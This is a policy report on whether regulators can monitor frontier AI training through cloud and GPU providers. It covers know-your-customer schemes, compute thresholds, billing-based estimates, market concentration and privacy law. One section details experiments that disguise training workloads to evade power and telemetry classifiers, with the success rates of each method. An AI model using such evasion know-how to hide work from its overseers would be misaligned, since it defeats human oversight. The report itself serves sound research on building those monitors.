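# GPU Clouds, National Clusters and Self-Built Data Centers: Can Regulators Still Monitor AI Through the Cloud?

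## Why regulators looked to the large cloud companies

Cloud-level monitoring is a proposed form of AI oversight in which companies that rent out AI chips would identify their customers, record very large uses of the chips and report those uses to a government regulator. Banks already have similar duties to verify who their clients are and report suspicious transfers. Microsoft and a small circle of AI policy researchers developed the proposal in 2023 and 2024, when most developers of advanced AI rented their machines from a few very large cloud companies, so a regulator would have had to deal with only those few firms.

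### Compute, chips and clusters

Compute is the processing power of AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images on screens, and most of the world's AI compute comes from chips designed by one company, Nvidia. The word "compute" can mean either the number of operations a chip performs each second or the total number used to complete a piece of work. Rules about hardware tend to use the first meaning, and rules about AI models tend to use the second.

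A cluster is a set of chips, usually inside one data center, with connections fast enough for them to work as a single system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles its *AI Chip Sales* database from company accounts and analysts' estimates, and converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) according to its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world total had passed 15 million H100e and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice the consumption of New York City.

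Developers use clusters mainly for training and inference. In training, the chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, using a vast amount of data, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question in a chatbot. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but people ask for so many answers that inference already used most AI compute when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

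Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) also takes far more chips working together than running one does. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts training at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs and running a copy of the model at only a few. A regulator can therefore monitor frontier training by looking for a limited number of very large sites, but would have to look almost everywhere to monitor every use of a model. The cloud proposals concentrated on training for this reason.

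### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on four properties. A large cluster is easy to detect because it fills an industrial building and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of US households. Its owner can exclude people from it, at the crudest by cutting the power, and a chip that one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else. Anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed, and very few firms make them.

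Data and algorithms are much harder to control. A paper that describes a better training method is easy to copy, and taking it off a website doesn't remove the copies already made. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and rate neither data nor algorithms high on any. The ratings are their own judgement, though the reverse order would be hard to defend.

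Satellite images can show a data center, but most large data centers do ordinary computing. Even if a building is known to be full of AI chips, outside observers cannot tell who is using them or for what. Someone with access to the machines has to supply that information, which is why regulators looked to the cloud companies.

### Two chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few firms that rules placed on them reach nearly everyone downstream. In *Weaponized interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) studied such positions in the internet and in SWIFT, the messaging system between banks. They found that a state can use these positions to deny an adversary access to the network, which they call the chokepoint effect, or to gather information from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

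A few companies make AI chips, and a larger number rent them out. For manufacturing, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists one maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits (ASML, in the Netherlands), three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, that fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at both stages with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

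| Stage | Largest firms | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | top three, 63% | 1,410 | about 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory | three firms, 100% | 4,174 | about 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | about 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |

US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800 on this measure, and the cloud is below that threshold. The cloud figure is based on revenue from all cloud infrastructure, including websites and databases, which Akimitsu describes as a stand-in for installed capacity. It is weak evidence of who holds the AI chips. Still, the gap between seven firms and one is wide enough that arguments about the chip-making chokepoint do not automatically apply to the cloud. People who write about "the compute supply chain" as one concentrated thing tend to overlook this difference.

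The two stages also suit different purposes. A chip maker can refuse a sale, but it largely loses control of the chip once it is sold, and Barnett judges it considerably easier to track new production than chips already sold and distributed. A company that rents out chips deals with the user throughout the rental. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the cloud offers the panopticon effect and much of the chokepoint effect, since the provider can cut off a customer's access.

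### How the cloud proposals arose

Microsoft proposed an early version of oversight through the cloud in May 2023. At the time, it ran the clearest example of the arrangement that regulators hoped to use. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 GPUs exclusively for OpenAI, which used it to develop GPT-4. *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), written by Microsoft's president, proposed extending banks' know-your-customer (KYC) duty to cover a developer's cloud, a service's customers and AI-generated content. Governments would license both the most capable models and the data centers behind them. The operator of a licensed data center would secure the models it hosted and, for sensitive uses, know who was using them. Smith also suggested that operators report any use of compute large enough to look like a major training run.

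Microsoft sells cloud services, and large firms can meet licensing requirements more easily than small ones. Sastry and colleagues report that critics of AI licensing in general warned it could keep out competitors or let the industry capture its regulator.

In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most capable AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim (2023) addressed this gap in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, and advised against a blanket ban on such rentals. They argued that a government cannot recall an exported chip or control its use, whereas a rental gives the customer only a certain amount of computing at a certain time, and the provider can cut it off. They wanted providers to verify the identity and ultimate owners of any customer whose use crossed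 a set level, and to report those who matched a government profile of high risk. Providers already have the usage figures they would need to apply such a limit, because they bill by the chip-hour.

Egan and Heim acknowledge that the banking precedent was less encouraging than the analogy suggests. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and banks mostly ignored them until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then learned to split their deposits into sums below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

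*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expanded the scheme into a general account of how compute providers, meaning companies of any size or type that give others access to AI chips, could help regulate AI. It compared them to airlines, which governments require to check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding. Compute providers could similarly secure AI systems against theft, keep records, verify what customers say about their work and enforce rules by withdrawing access. One provider typically serves several AI companies, so a regulator can reach many developers through it, and the provider can identify the few customers whose scale deserves attention. By then, the Biden administration was drafting a rule to require identification of foreign cloud customers under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January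 2025.

The idea was still under discussion in 2026, after the order had ended. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies tell the US export-control agency twice a year how much compute each customer has used. It adds that providers would probably have to share information, since a customer could split its work among several of them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) expresses more doubt, citing an objection that customer identification for cloud services conflicts with privacy law.

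### What a training threshold means

All these schemes need a rule for which customers they cover. The usual rule is a training threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10^26 operations and required developers of models above it to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which gives the developer further duties.

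The total number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, times the seconds they run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% of that speed, a 90-day run needs about 32,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations and about 3,200 to reach 10^25. Far more companies can assemble the smaller cluster, so the threshold largely determines how many operators a regulator has to watch.

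Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. That would have covered only a handful of models in 2023 and spared everyone else the paperwork. Nobody involved expected compute to remain a good measure for long. Smith called it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do and wanted to replace it with tests of capability.

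The main problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about seven months to two years. If a government lowers its threshold to keep up, its rules will cover smaller clusters and therefore more operators. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

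### How many providers the proposals expected

The proposals were expected to apply to only a few companies. Sastry and colleagues named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the dominant clouds outside China. Egan and Heim, whose list also included Nvidia and Oracle, expected their scheme to affect "a small number of customers for a small number of US compute providers". Heim and colleagues used banks as their model and noted that providers able to support frontier AI were "much fewer in number than banks".

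They also expected most developers to keep renting. Egan and Heim thought AI's compute demands made it impractical for most developers to build and maintain their own data centers. But each proposal allowed for developers that did build their own. Smith's licenses would let a developer "build or operate their own cloud infrastructure", provided it met the same standards. Egan and Heim wanted to keep the option of covering "in-house compute capability", though they thought the government would probably need additional legal authority to do so. Heim and colleagues went furthest by including "large compute owners who exclusively use their resources internally" in their analysis, so that a company could not avoid being covered by declining to call itself a customer.

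Such provisions settle who must report, but they don't address the harder problem of whether the reports are reliable. Heim and colleagues turned to cloud providers partly because AI companies may not report accurately on themselves. When a developer runs its own chips, the regulator must again rely on what the developer reports.

Three other sources of AI computing have since emerged alongside the hyperscalers, the largest data center companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and usually Oracle). GPU clouds, or neoclouds, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe, Nebius and Nscale. National clusters are AI computing capacity that a government backs for national purposes. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes these arrangements as ranging from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. Self-built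 data centers are sites that an AI developer builds or commissions for its own use, as xAI (now part of SpaceX) has done, with no independent cloud company between the developer and the chips.

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated, which supports the original assumption. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Barnett warns that being able to see a large share may not be enough if the remainder could support a big training run. On a stock of 15 million H100e, the remaining 29% comes to more than 4 million, over a hundred times the cluster in the 10^26 example above. That remainder is spread among a growing number of owners, which raises the question of whether a regulator can still monitor AI through the companies that run the chips.

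## What a compute provider can see and report

A compute provider learns a lot about its customers without looking at their work. It has to know whom to bill, which machines it handed over and how long the customer kept them, and its engineers watch power and network traffic to catch faults. Cloud-level monitoring would reuse this business information. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and found that both large and small companies often collected the technical data their scheme would need.

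They give the provider four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They consider it highly feasible with existing tools for providers to keep records and, as enforcers, to close accounts. They think providers could probably verify identities and broad types of work, but they are less confident about security. The usual protections stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers, and someone who steals a finished model doesn't need to rent chips for a training run that a provider might report.

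### Sign-up and allocation

Monitoring starts when a customer opens an account. Providers routinely collect legal names, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and the IP addresses from which people log in. Customers can falsify much of this, so Heim and colleagues suggest subjecting the largest customers to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners. Such checks would be far too expensive for every account, but very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

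*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds two checks. The provider would compare the customer, its directors and its owners with US sanctions and export-control lists, and compare the declared use of the chips with the customer's line of business. For example, a biology laboratory that wanted an unusually large amount of compute would have to explain why. The paper rates thorough identity checks as moderately effective and the line-of-business check as weak, since front companies can defeat it.

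A customer who orders tens of thousands of AI chips with a fast network between them is much more likely to be planning a large training run than one who orders a few hundred. The provider knows which machines can communicate with each other, and so which ones could take part in the same job. Before any computing starts, it can calculate the most computation the customer could do during the rental.

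### Metering and the estimate of compute

Providers bill some rentals by the second or the hour and reserve other machines for days or months. Either way, they end up with a record of how many chips a customer had and for how long. Those are two of the four numbers that go into a count of operations:

**operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time**

Utilization, the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

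A 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,500 H100s, assuming a 16-bit peak of 0.989 × 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% utilization. A developer with 100,000 chips could finish in about 29 days. In both cases the customer uses about 70 million chip-hours, which the provider would notice in its billing records.

The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same 90-day run would take around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilization. The lower utilization alone would raise the number to only about 38,000. The rest of the gap implies an assumed chip speed of roughly 0.63 × 10^15 operations a second, well below the H100's 16-bit peak.

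A provider can measure utilization with counters built into the chips. Otherwise, it can assume a standard figure or estimate utilization from power consumption, although power does not rise in proportion to the work done. The choice matters most near a threshold. For a customer using 32,500 H100s for 90 days, assuming 30% utilization gives 7.5 × 10^25 operations and assuming 50% gives 1.25 × 10^26, so the same bill could put the customer above or below a threshold of 10^26. The number format adds uncertainty, because an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones and some developers have trained large models in 8 bits. A rule that relies on billing data would work better if it fixed these assumptions in advance or set its limit in chip-hours.

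In an example from its guidance, the European Commission converts 370,000 H100-hours spent on a small language model to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. That implies utilization of about 49% of the H100's 16-bit peak. At 40%, the total would have been 5.3 × 10^23.

*Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU AI Act, distinguishes this hardware-based method from one based on the model itself. For a typical language model, the model-based method multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Another model in the Commission's guidance has 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The developer knows both figures, but a compute provider normally knows neither. A regulator that received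 both the developer's calculation and the provider's could compare them and ask about any large discrepancy.

The provider's total covers everything the customer did on the chips, which might be one large training run, a dozen smaller ones or a chatbot with millions of users. The total is therefore an upper limit on the size of any single run on that provider's machines, so a total below the threshold rules out a run above it there. A total above the threshold does not show that the customer trained a model of that size. The total also leaves out whatever the customer did elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that each provider's billing records cover only its own services, which matters if one developer uses many suppliers.

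### Telling training from inference

To find out what the chips were used for, a provider can look for physical differences between training and inference. Inference consists only of forward passes, in which the model makes a prediction. Each training step also has a backward pass and an optimizer update. The backward pass works out how each weight contributed to the error, and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. During the optimizer update, which changes the weights, the chip spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly falls. Training repeats this cycle thousands of times, which leaves a regular pattern in the chip's power consumption.

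Large training runs have other recognisable features. Heim and colleagues expected them to use thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with data moving between the chips in regular patterns and little internet traffic. A public chatbot, by contrast, exchanges data with its users all day. The provider can observe these patterns without reading the customer's code or data.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that number precision is too unreliable to distinguish training from inference, despite the belief that training needs more precise numbers. Changes to the weights in a chip's memory would be better evidence, but the report expected that a workable method could take up to three years to develop.

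Researchers have had good results classifying workloads that no one had tried hard to disguise. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs, using data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster. They doubt these results would carry over to commercial data centers, where hardware and software vary more, and think even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government. As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described performance against deliberate disguise as untested.

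Two sets of experiments have since begun to fill that gap. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training runs. Its accuracy generally stayed above 90% on types of data center GPU it had not encountered before, but it transferred poorly between consumer and data center chips.

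A 3% false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong when training is rare. Suppose a provider screened 1,000 large jobs, of which ten were training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would probably flag all ten, along with about 30 others, so three out of four alarms would be wrong. Screening only the biggest customers would reduce the number of non-training jobs checked. The classifier also gives a probability, which lets the user decide how much evidence to require. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to tolerate more false alarms than a provider worried about its customers.

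They then disguised training in 20 general ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other 19. The classifier's accuracy averaged 92%, but it caught less than 90% of the training under five of the disguises, and its accuracy ranged from 43% to 87% in the hardest cases.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe outside the chip to measure the electric current feeding a single Nvidia H200. From five seconds of recording, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising the workload. A detector trained on other disguises caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, until an additional rule raised the rate to at least 98%.

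The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. A 90-day run would therefore take between 125 and 293 days, or need proportionally more chips. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that disguise would be expensive, and these measurements support that claim, at least for a single chip. Both experiments were far smaller than a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. A cluster of 30,000 GPUs gives a provider much more network traffic to study, so detection could well be easier there, but that is a guess.

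False alarms may be the harder problem for methods that use power alone. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested its detection rules on five loads that were not training, including a power controller that switched in a regular cycle and inference requests that arrived in regular bursts. The rules classified all five as training, because a power meter records only the rhythm and size of the load.

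Another approach is to check what the customer declares. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares a chip's electric current with the pattern expected from the declared work. Such a detector can look for any departure from the declaration, so it doesn't need examples of every kind of training. Heim and colleagues recommended a similar procedure, in which the provider collects a declaration from each large customer, checks it automatically and has people follow up on doubtful cases.

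### Reinforcement learning and heavy inference

Even a perfect classifier would face a problem of definition. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise large-scale inference and pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset. Developers then refine the model, often with reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a problem, another program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

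Producing those attempts is inference. Developers can assign it to one group of chips and the weight updates to another, so a provider that classified each machine separately might label much of the job as inference. A regulator would have to decide whether the compute used to produce the attempts counts towards a training threshold. If it does, the provider needs to know which machines worked on the same project, and it may have to ask the customer.

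Even developers find it hard to sort their compute by use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides an AI company's compute among seven uses: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to outside customers. It says companies are likely to track their compute closely for cost reasons, but that the main difficulty is sorting uses into categories. This is harder for a landlord who has only power and traffic readings.

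Longer inference can also make a finished model more capable. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* considers whether providers could watch for unusually heavy inference, such as someone using AI to search software for security flaws. It argues that such use probably wouldn't stand out among legitimate customers who also run models at length. A company's own coding agents may also work around the clock with little outside traffic. On the coarser signals, this looks rather like training.

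### Managed services, bare-metal rental and encrypted computing

How much a provider can observe depends on what it sells. In a managed service, the provider runs much of the software that schedules and carries out the job. It can usually read the chips' activity counters and could often examine the job's settings, although contracts and internal rules restrict access to customers' code and data.

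In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole machines and is responsible for all the software on them. The provider still controls the network and can measure the power that each machine draws. Readings from inside the chips are less dependable, because they pass through software that the customer controls. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a tenant, who controls only its own programs, and an operator, who controls the entire software system. A bare-metal customer is much closer to the operator, so Rahman and Tajdari's method would need hardware that prevents anyone from switching off or altering the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's external probe does not depend on the customer's software, but somebody has to install and guard it.

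Confidential computing encrypts a customer's data even while the chip is working on it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes versions from Amazon, Microsoft and Google that prevent the companies' own staff from reading the data. The provider can still see the number of chips, the length of the rental and the electricity bill.

| Information | Managed service | Bare-metal rental | Confidential computing |
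|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity, payments, chips and hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activity counters inside the chips | Usually | Only with the customer's help or tamper-proof hardware | Depends on the set-up |
| Code, data and model | Sometimes possible, but contracts restrict it | Not normally | Only what the customer chooses to prove |

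A provider can therefore count chips and hours under any of these arrangements, but on bare metal it may have to assume how heavily the chips were used. Confidential computing could also help a regulator by letting a customer prove a particular fact, such as which safety test it ran on a model, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

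### The privacy objection

If providers cannot read encrypted work, a government might try to force them to. Lu argues that this could violate the US Constitution in two ways.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A private company can search its own systems, but courts may treat it as the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the authorities. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not such an agent when it scanned files for images of child abuse, because the law required it only to report images it knew about. Providers that had to inspect customers' training data would find it harder to argue that they were not government agents. Providers don't inspect this data now, and they have built services specifically to prevent themselves from doing so.

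The customer must also have had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr rejected that sort of comparison in 2001, arguing that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which the law never protected. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since given digital records more protection, in cases about the contents and location data of mobile phones. No court had settled the matter for data in the cloud when Lu wrote.

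Lu's other argument relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Some courts treat computer code as speech, so an order to write decryption software could force a company to express something it disagrees with. This argument seems weaker because courts distinguish expressive code from code that only performs a function, and the best-known test, Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone for the FBI in 2016, ended without a ruling.

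Neither argument does much to protect billing records. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because the phone company records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs the same way. A requirement to report plain facts, such as the date of a training run and the compute it used, would probably survive a First Amendment challenge too. Lu acknowledges that the less information regulators receive, the less useful the scheme becomes.

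For a compute threshold, the loss is fairly small. A provider can use chip counts, hours and an agreed utilization rate to identify every customer that could have passed 10^26 operations on its machines. These figures don't show what a model can do or why someone built it. A draft US rule of January 2024 would have gone further by requiring providers to report foreign customers' training of large models that could assist malicious hacking. Lu thinks judgments about what a model could do are more vulnerable in court than plain usage figures.

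Workload classification falls between the two. It can use readings that providers already hold, but it produces a probability rather than a business record. A provider that built a classifier only because the law required one would also struggle to claim an independent reason for the search.

### Reports and enforcement

Heim and colleagues would limit what providers send to the government. In many cases, a provider could keep its records and release them in response to a lawful request, or report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Very large training runs might justify automatic reports.

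*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes routine twice-yearly reports. The provider would add up each customer's jobs, check the sum against the chip-hours it had billed and submit the total with supporting records. The reports would create a useful history, but they could lag well behind the work they describe. A customer with 100,000 H100s could begin and finish a 10^26 run in the month after one report, and the regulator would hear of it five months later.

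Earlier warning has to come when the provider allocates compute. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold a large cluster until the customer proves that it has notified the government or obtained any necessary approval. The size of the order triggers this check, so it doesn't depend on classification.

Once a job is running, the provider can reduce the number of chips, pause the work during an inquiry or close the account. It cannot reliably block one particular model, because that would require access to the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues add that the US government would need new legal authority to require providers to halt training runs that break safety rules.

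Enforcement also costs the provider money, because it can't bill for chips it withdraws. The conflict of interest is worse when the provider has invested in the developer or belongs to the same company, because both then profit from fast progress and have a reason to agree on a false report. For those cases, Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections and, where a developer runs its own chips, possibly direct inspection by the regulator.

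## How AI chips are divided among owners, operators and users

How much AI a regulator could monitor through compute providers depends on which companies hold the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of AI chips rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, which suggests that newer operators were not eroding their position. Yet GPU clouds more than tripled their revenue in the last year of that period. Epoch AI's figures for early 2026 were not yet final and are not included here.

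Both can be true because ownership and revenue measure different things. The company that owns a chip may not be the one that rents it to the final customer, and many owners never rent out their chips.

### From chip sales to owners

Few companies publish a list of their AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates chip sales and divides the chips among buyers. Some chips are easy to assign. Through 2025, Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed (Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), so Epoch AI assigns each company all of its own. It assigns Huawei's chips to China as a whole.

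Nvidia's chips are harder to divide among owners because the company has many customers and often sells through server manufacturers. Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data center revenue comes from its biggest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI uses estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia to divide that portion among companies. For example, analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft accounted for just over 21% of data center sales. Hyperscalers also pay an estimated 5% to 10% less for servers than GPU clouds do, so they get 3% to 6% more chips for the same spending than average prices would suggest.

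Epoch AI then compares the results with companies' capital spending. It raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data center sales from about 11% to about 13% because the lower figure would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's budget was shrinking during an AI building boom.

A few owners disclose enough for a more direct estimate. CoreWeave, the largest GPU cloud, reported having 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, but for each quarter of 2025 it published only its power capacity. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each increase in capacity represents by assuming that an H100 and its supporting equipment need about 1.5 kilowatts, and newer models 2.1 to 2.3 kilowatts.

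To handle the uncertainty, Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo models, which repeat a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. It reports the median result as its headline figure and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the range. These ranges don't account for mistakes in the method itself. Epoch AI announced the ownership data in April 2026 in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It first estimated that the five companies owned about two-thirds of world compute, up from about 60% in early 2024. Its later figures are a few percentage points higher for both the start and the end of the period. They still show an increase, so the direction of change looks more reliable than the exact share.

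"Ownership" here means control of the chips more than legal title. Epoch AI may credit a jointly financed cluster entirely to the technology company involved. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the cloud company counts as the owner.

Much of the concentration comes from chips that Google and Amazon designed and kept off the open market. The five hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia compute, well below their share of total compute, and these chips account for most of the difference. Epoch AI finds that Google owned more compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. Oracle's growth also contributed to the concentration, as its capital spending rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in the year to November 2025.

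### What the GPU clouds' growth measures

Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) put GPU clouds' revenue at $9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, up 223% from a year earlier, and at more than $25 billion for the whole year.

A 223% increase multiplies GPU clouds' revenue by about 3.2, but the world's stock of AI compute also roughly tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If GPU clouds' chip holdings had grown in line with their revenue, their share of world compute would have risen by less than a tenth, for instance from 10% to 10.8%.

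GPU clouds' share of AI compute is uncertain because Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of the smaller owners. CoreWeave alone had about 4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave own roughly three-quarters of Nvidia compute, and other GPU clouds may own most of the rest. If so, GPU clouds together held at least an eighth of all AI compute.

GPU clouds gained a larger share of cloud revenue. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that quarterly spending on all cloud infrastructure rose by $29 billion in a year. If all the GPU clouds' revenue falls within that market, their share rose from about 3% to between 7% and 8%. The combined share of the three largest clouds has held fairly steady since. It slipped by one point, to 61%, in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy figures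 reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon's share fell from 29% to 26% and Microsoft's from 20% to 19%, while Google's rose from 13% to 16%.

Cloud revenue is a poor measure of who owns AI chips. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but had no cloud division. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received 2% of cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but its cloud partners own virtually all the compute it uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The same chip can also generate revenue twice, when a cloud company rents it to a developer and when the developer sells access to a model running on it.

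Synergy Research Group's definition of a GPU cloud makes its $9 billion total harder to interpret. *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* (October 2025) counted OpenAI as the largest GPU cloud, although OpenAI rents its chips and mainly sells access to models. By April 2026, Synergy was calling OpenAI and Anthropic a distinct category, but it did not specify whether the total included them.

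Some evidence suggests it did. CoreWeave's revenue that quarter was a little over $1.5 billion, and the company has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 GPU clouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that also holds for revenue, those 16 companies earned at most a little over $3 billion, which leaves almost $6 billion unexplained.

Some of the GPU clouds' growth also comes from the hyperscalers themselves. *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* (Christian, 2026) lists Microsoft and Google among their biggest customers. A hyperscaler needs two to four years to build a very large data center, whereas many GPU clouds move into former cryptocurrency mines that already have power and cooling. Leasing also leaves the GPU cloud with the ageing chips if demand falls. Nvidia encourages this leasing by investing in GPU clouds and allocating scarce chips to them, partly so that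 a few giant customers don't dominate its sales.

When Microsoft could not add chips fast enough for OpenAI, it leased them from CoreWeave and Lambda. Epoch AI counts such chips under the GPU cloud that leases them out, and Microsoft's payments add to that company's revenue, but the final customer still deals with Microsoft. A hyperscaler can therefore know who is using chips it doesn't own.

### How many providers there are

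A regulator also has to know how many companies to contact. The best count comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 GPU cloud providers in November 2025 and rated 84 of them, which together made up 95% of the market by volume. Rules for those 84 would therefore reach nearly all rented GPU capacity, but 84 is far more companies than Egan and Heim had expected to regulate.

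Other counts depend on how large a company has to be to be included. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) found nine GPU clouds among the 40 largest cloud providers by revenue, while Christian mapped 18 major specialists. viabandwidth (2026), a commercial directory, listed 588 operators in July 2026 and had used network evidence to verify 157 as direct operators. The others may include resellers, so 588 is best treated as a loose upper limit.

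The number of independent GPU clouds could fall. The consultancy Gartner forecasts that more than 80% of GPU clouds will lose their independence by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026). The research firm GlobalData similarly expects companies without strong financial backing to merge or sell themselves, according to Gibson's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (2026). Mergers would leave a regulator with fewer companies to deal with, though not necessarily fewer clusters.

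### Chips that no outside customer rents

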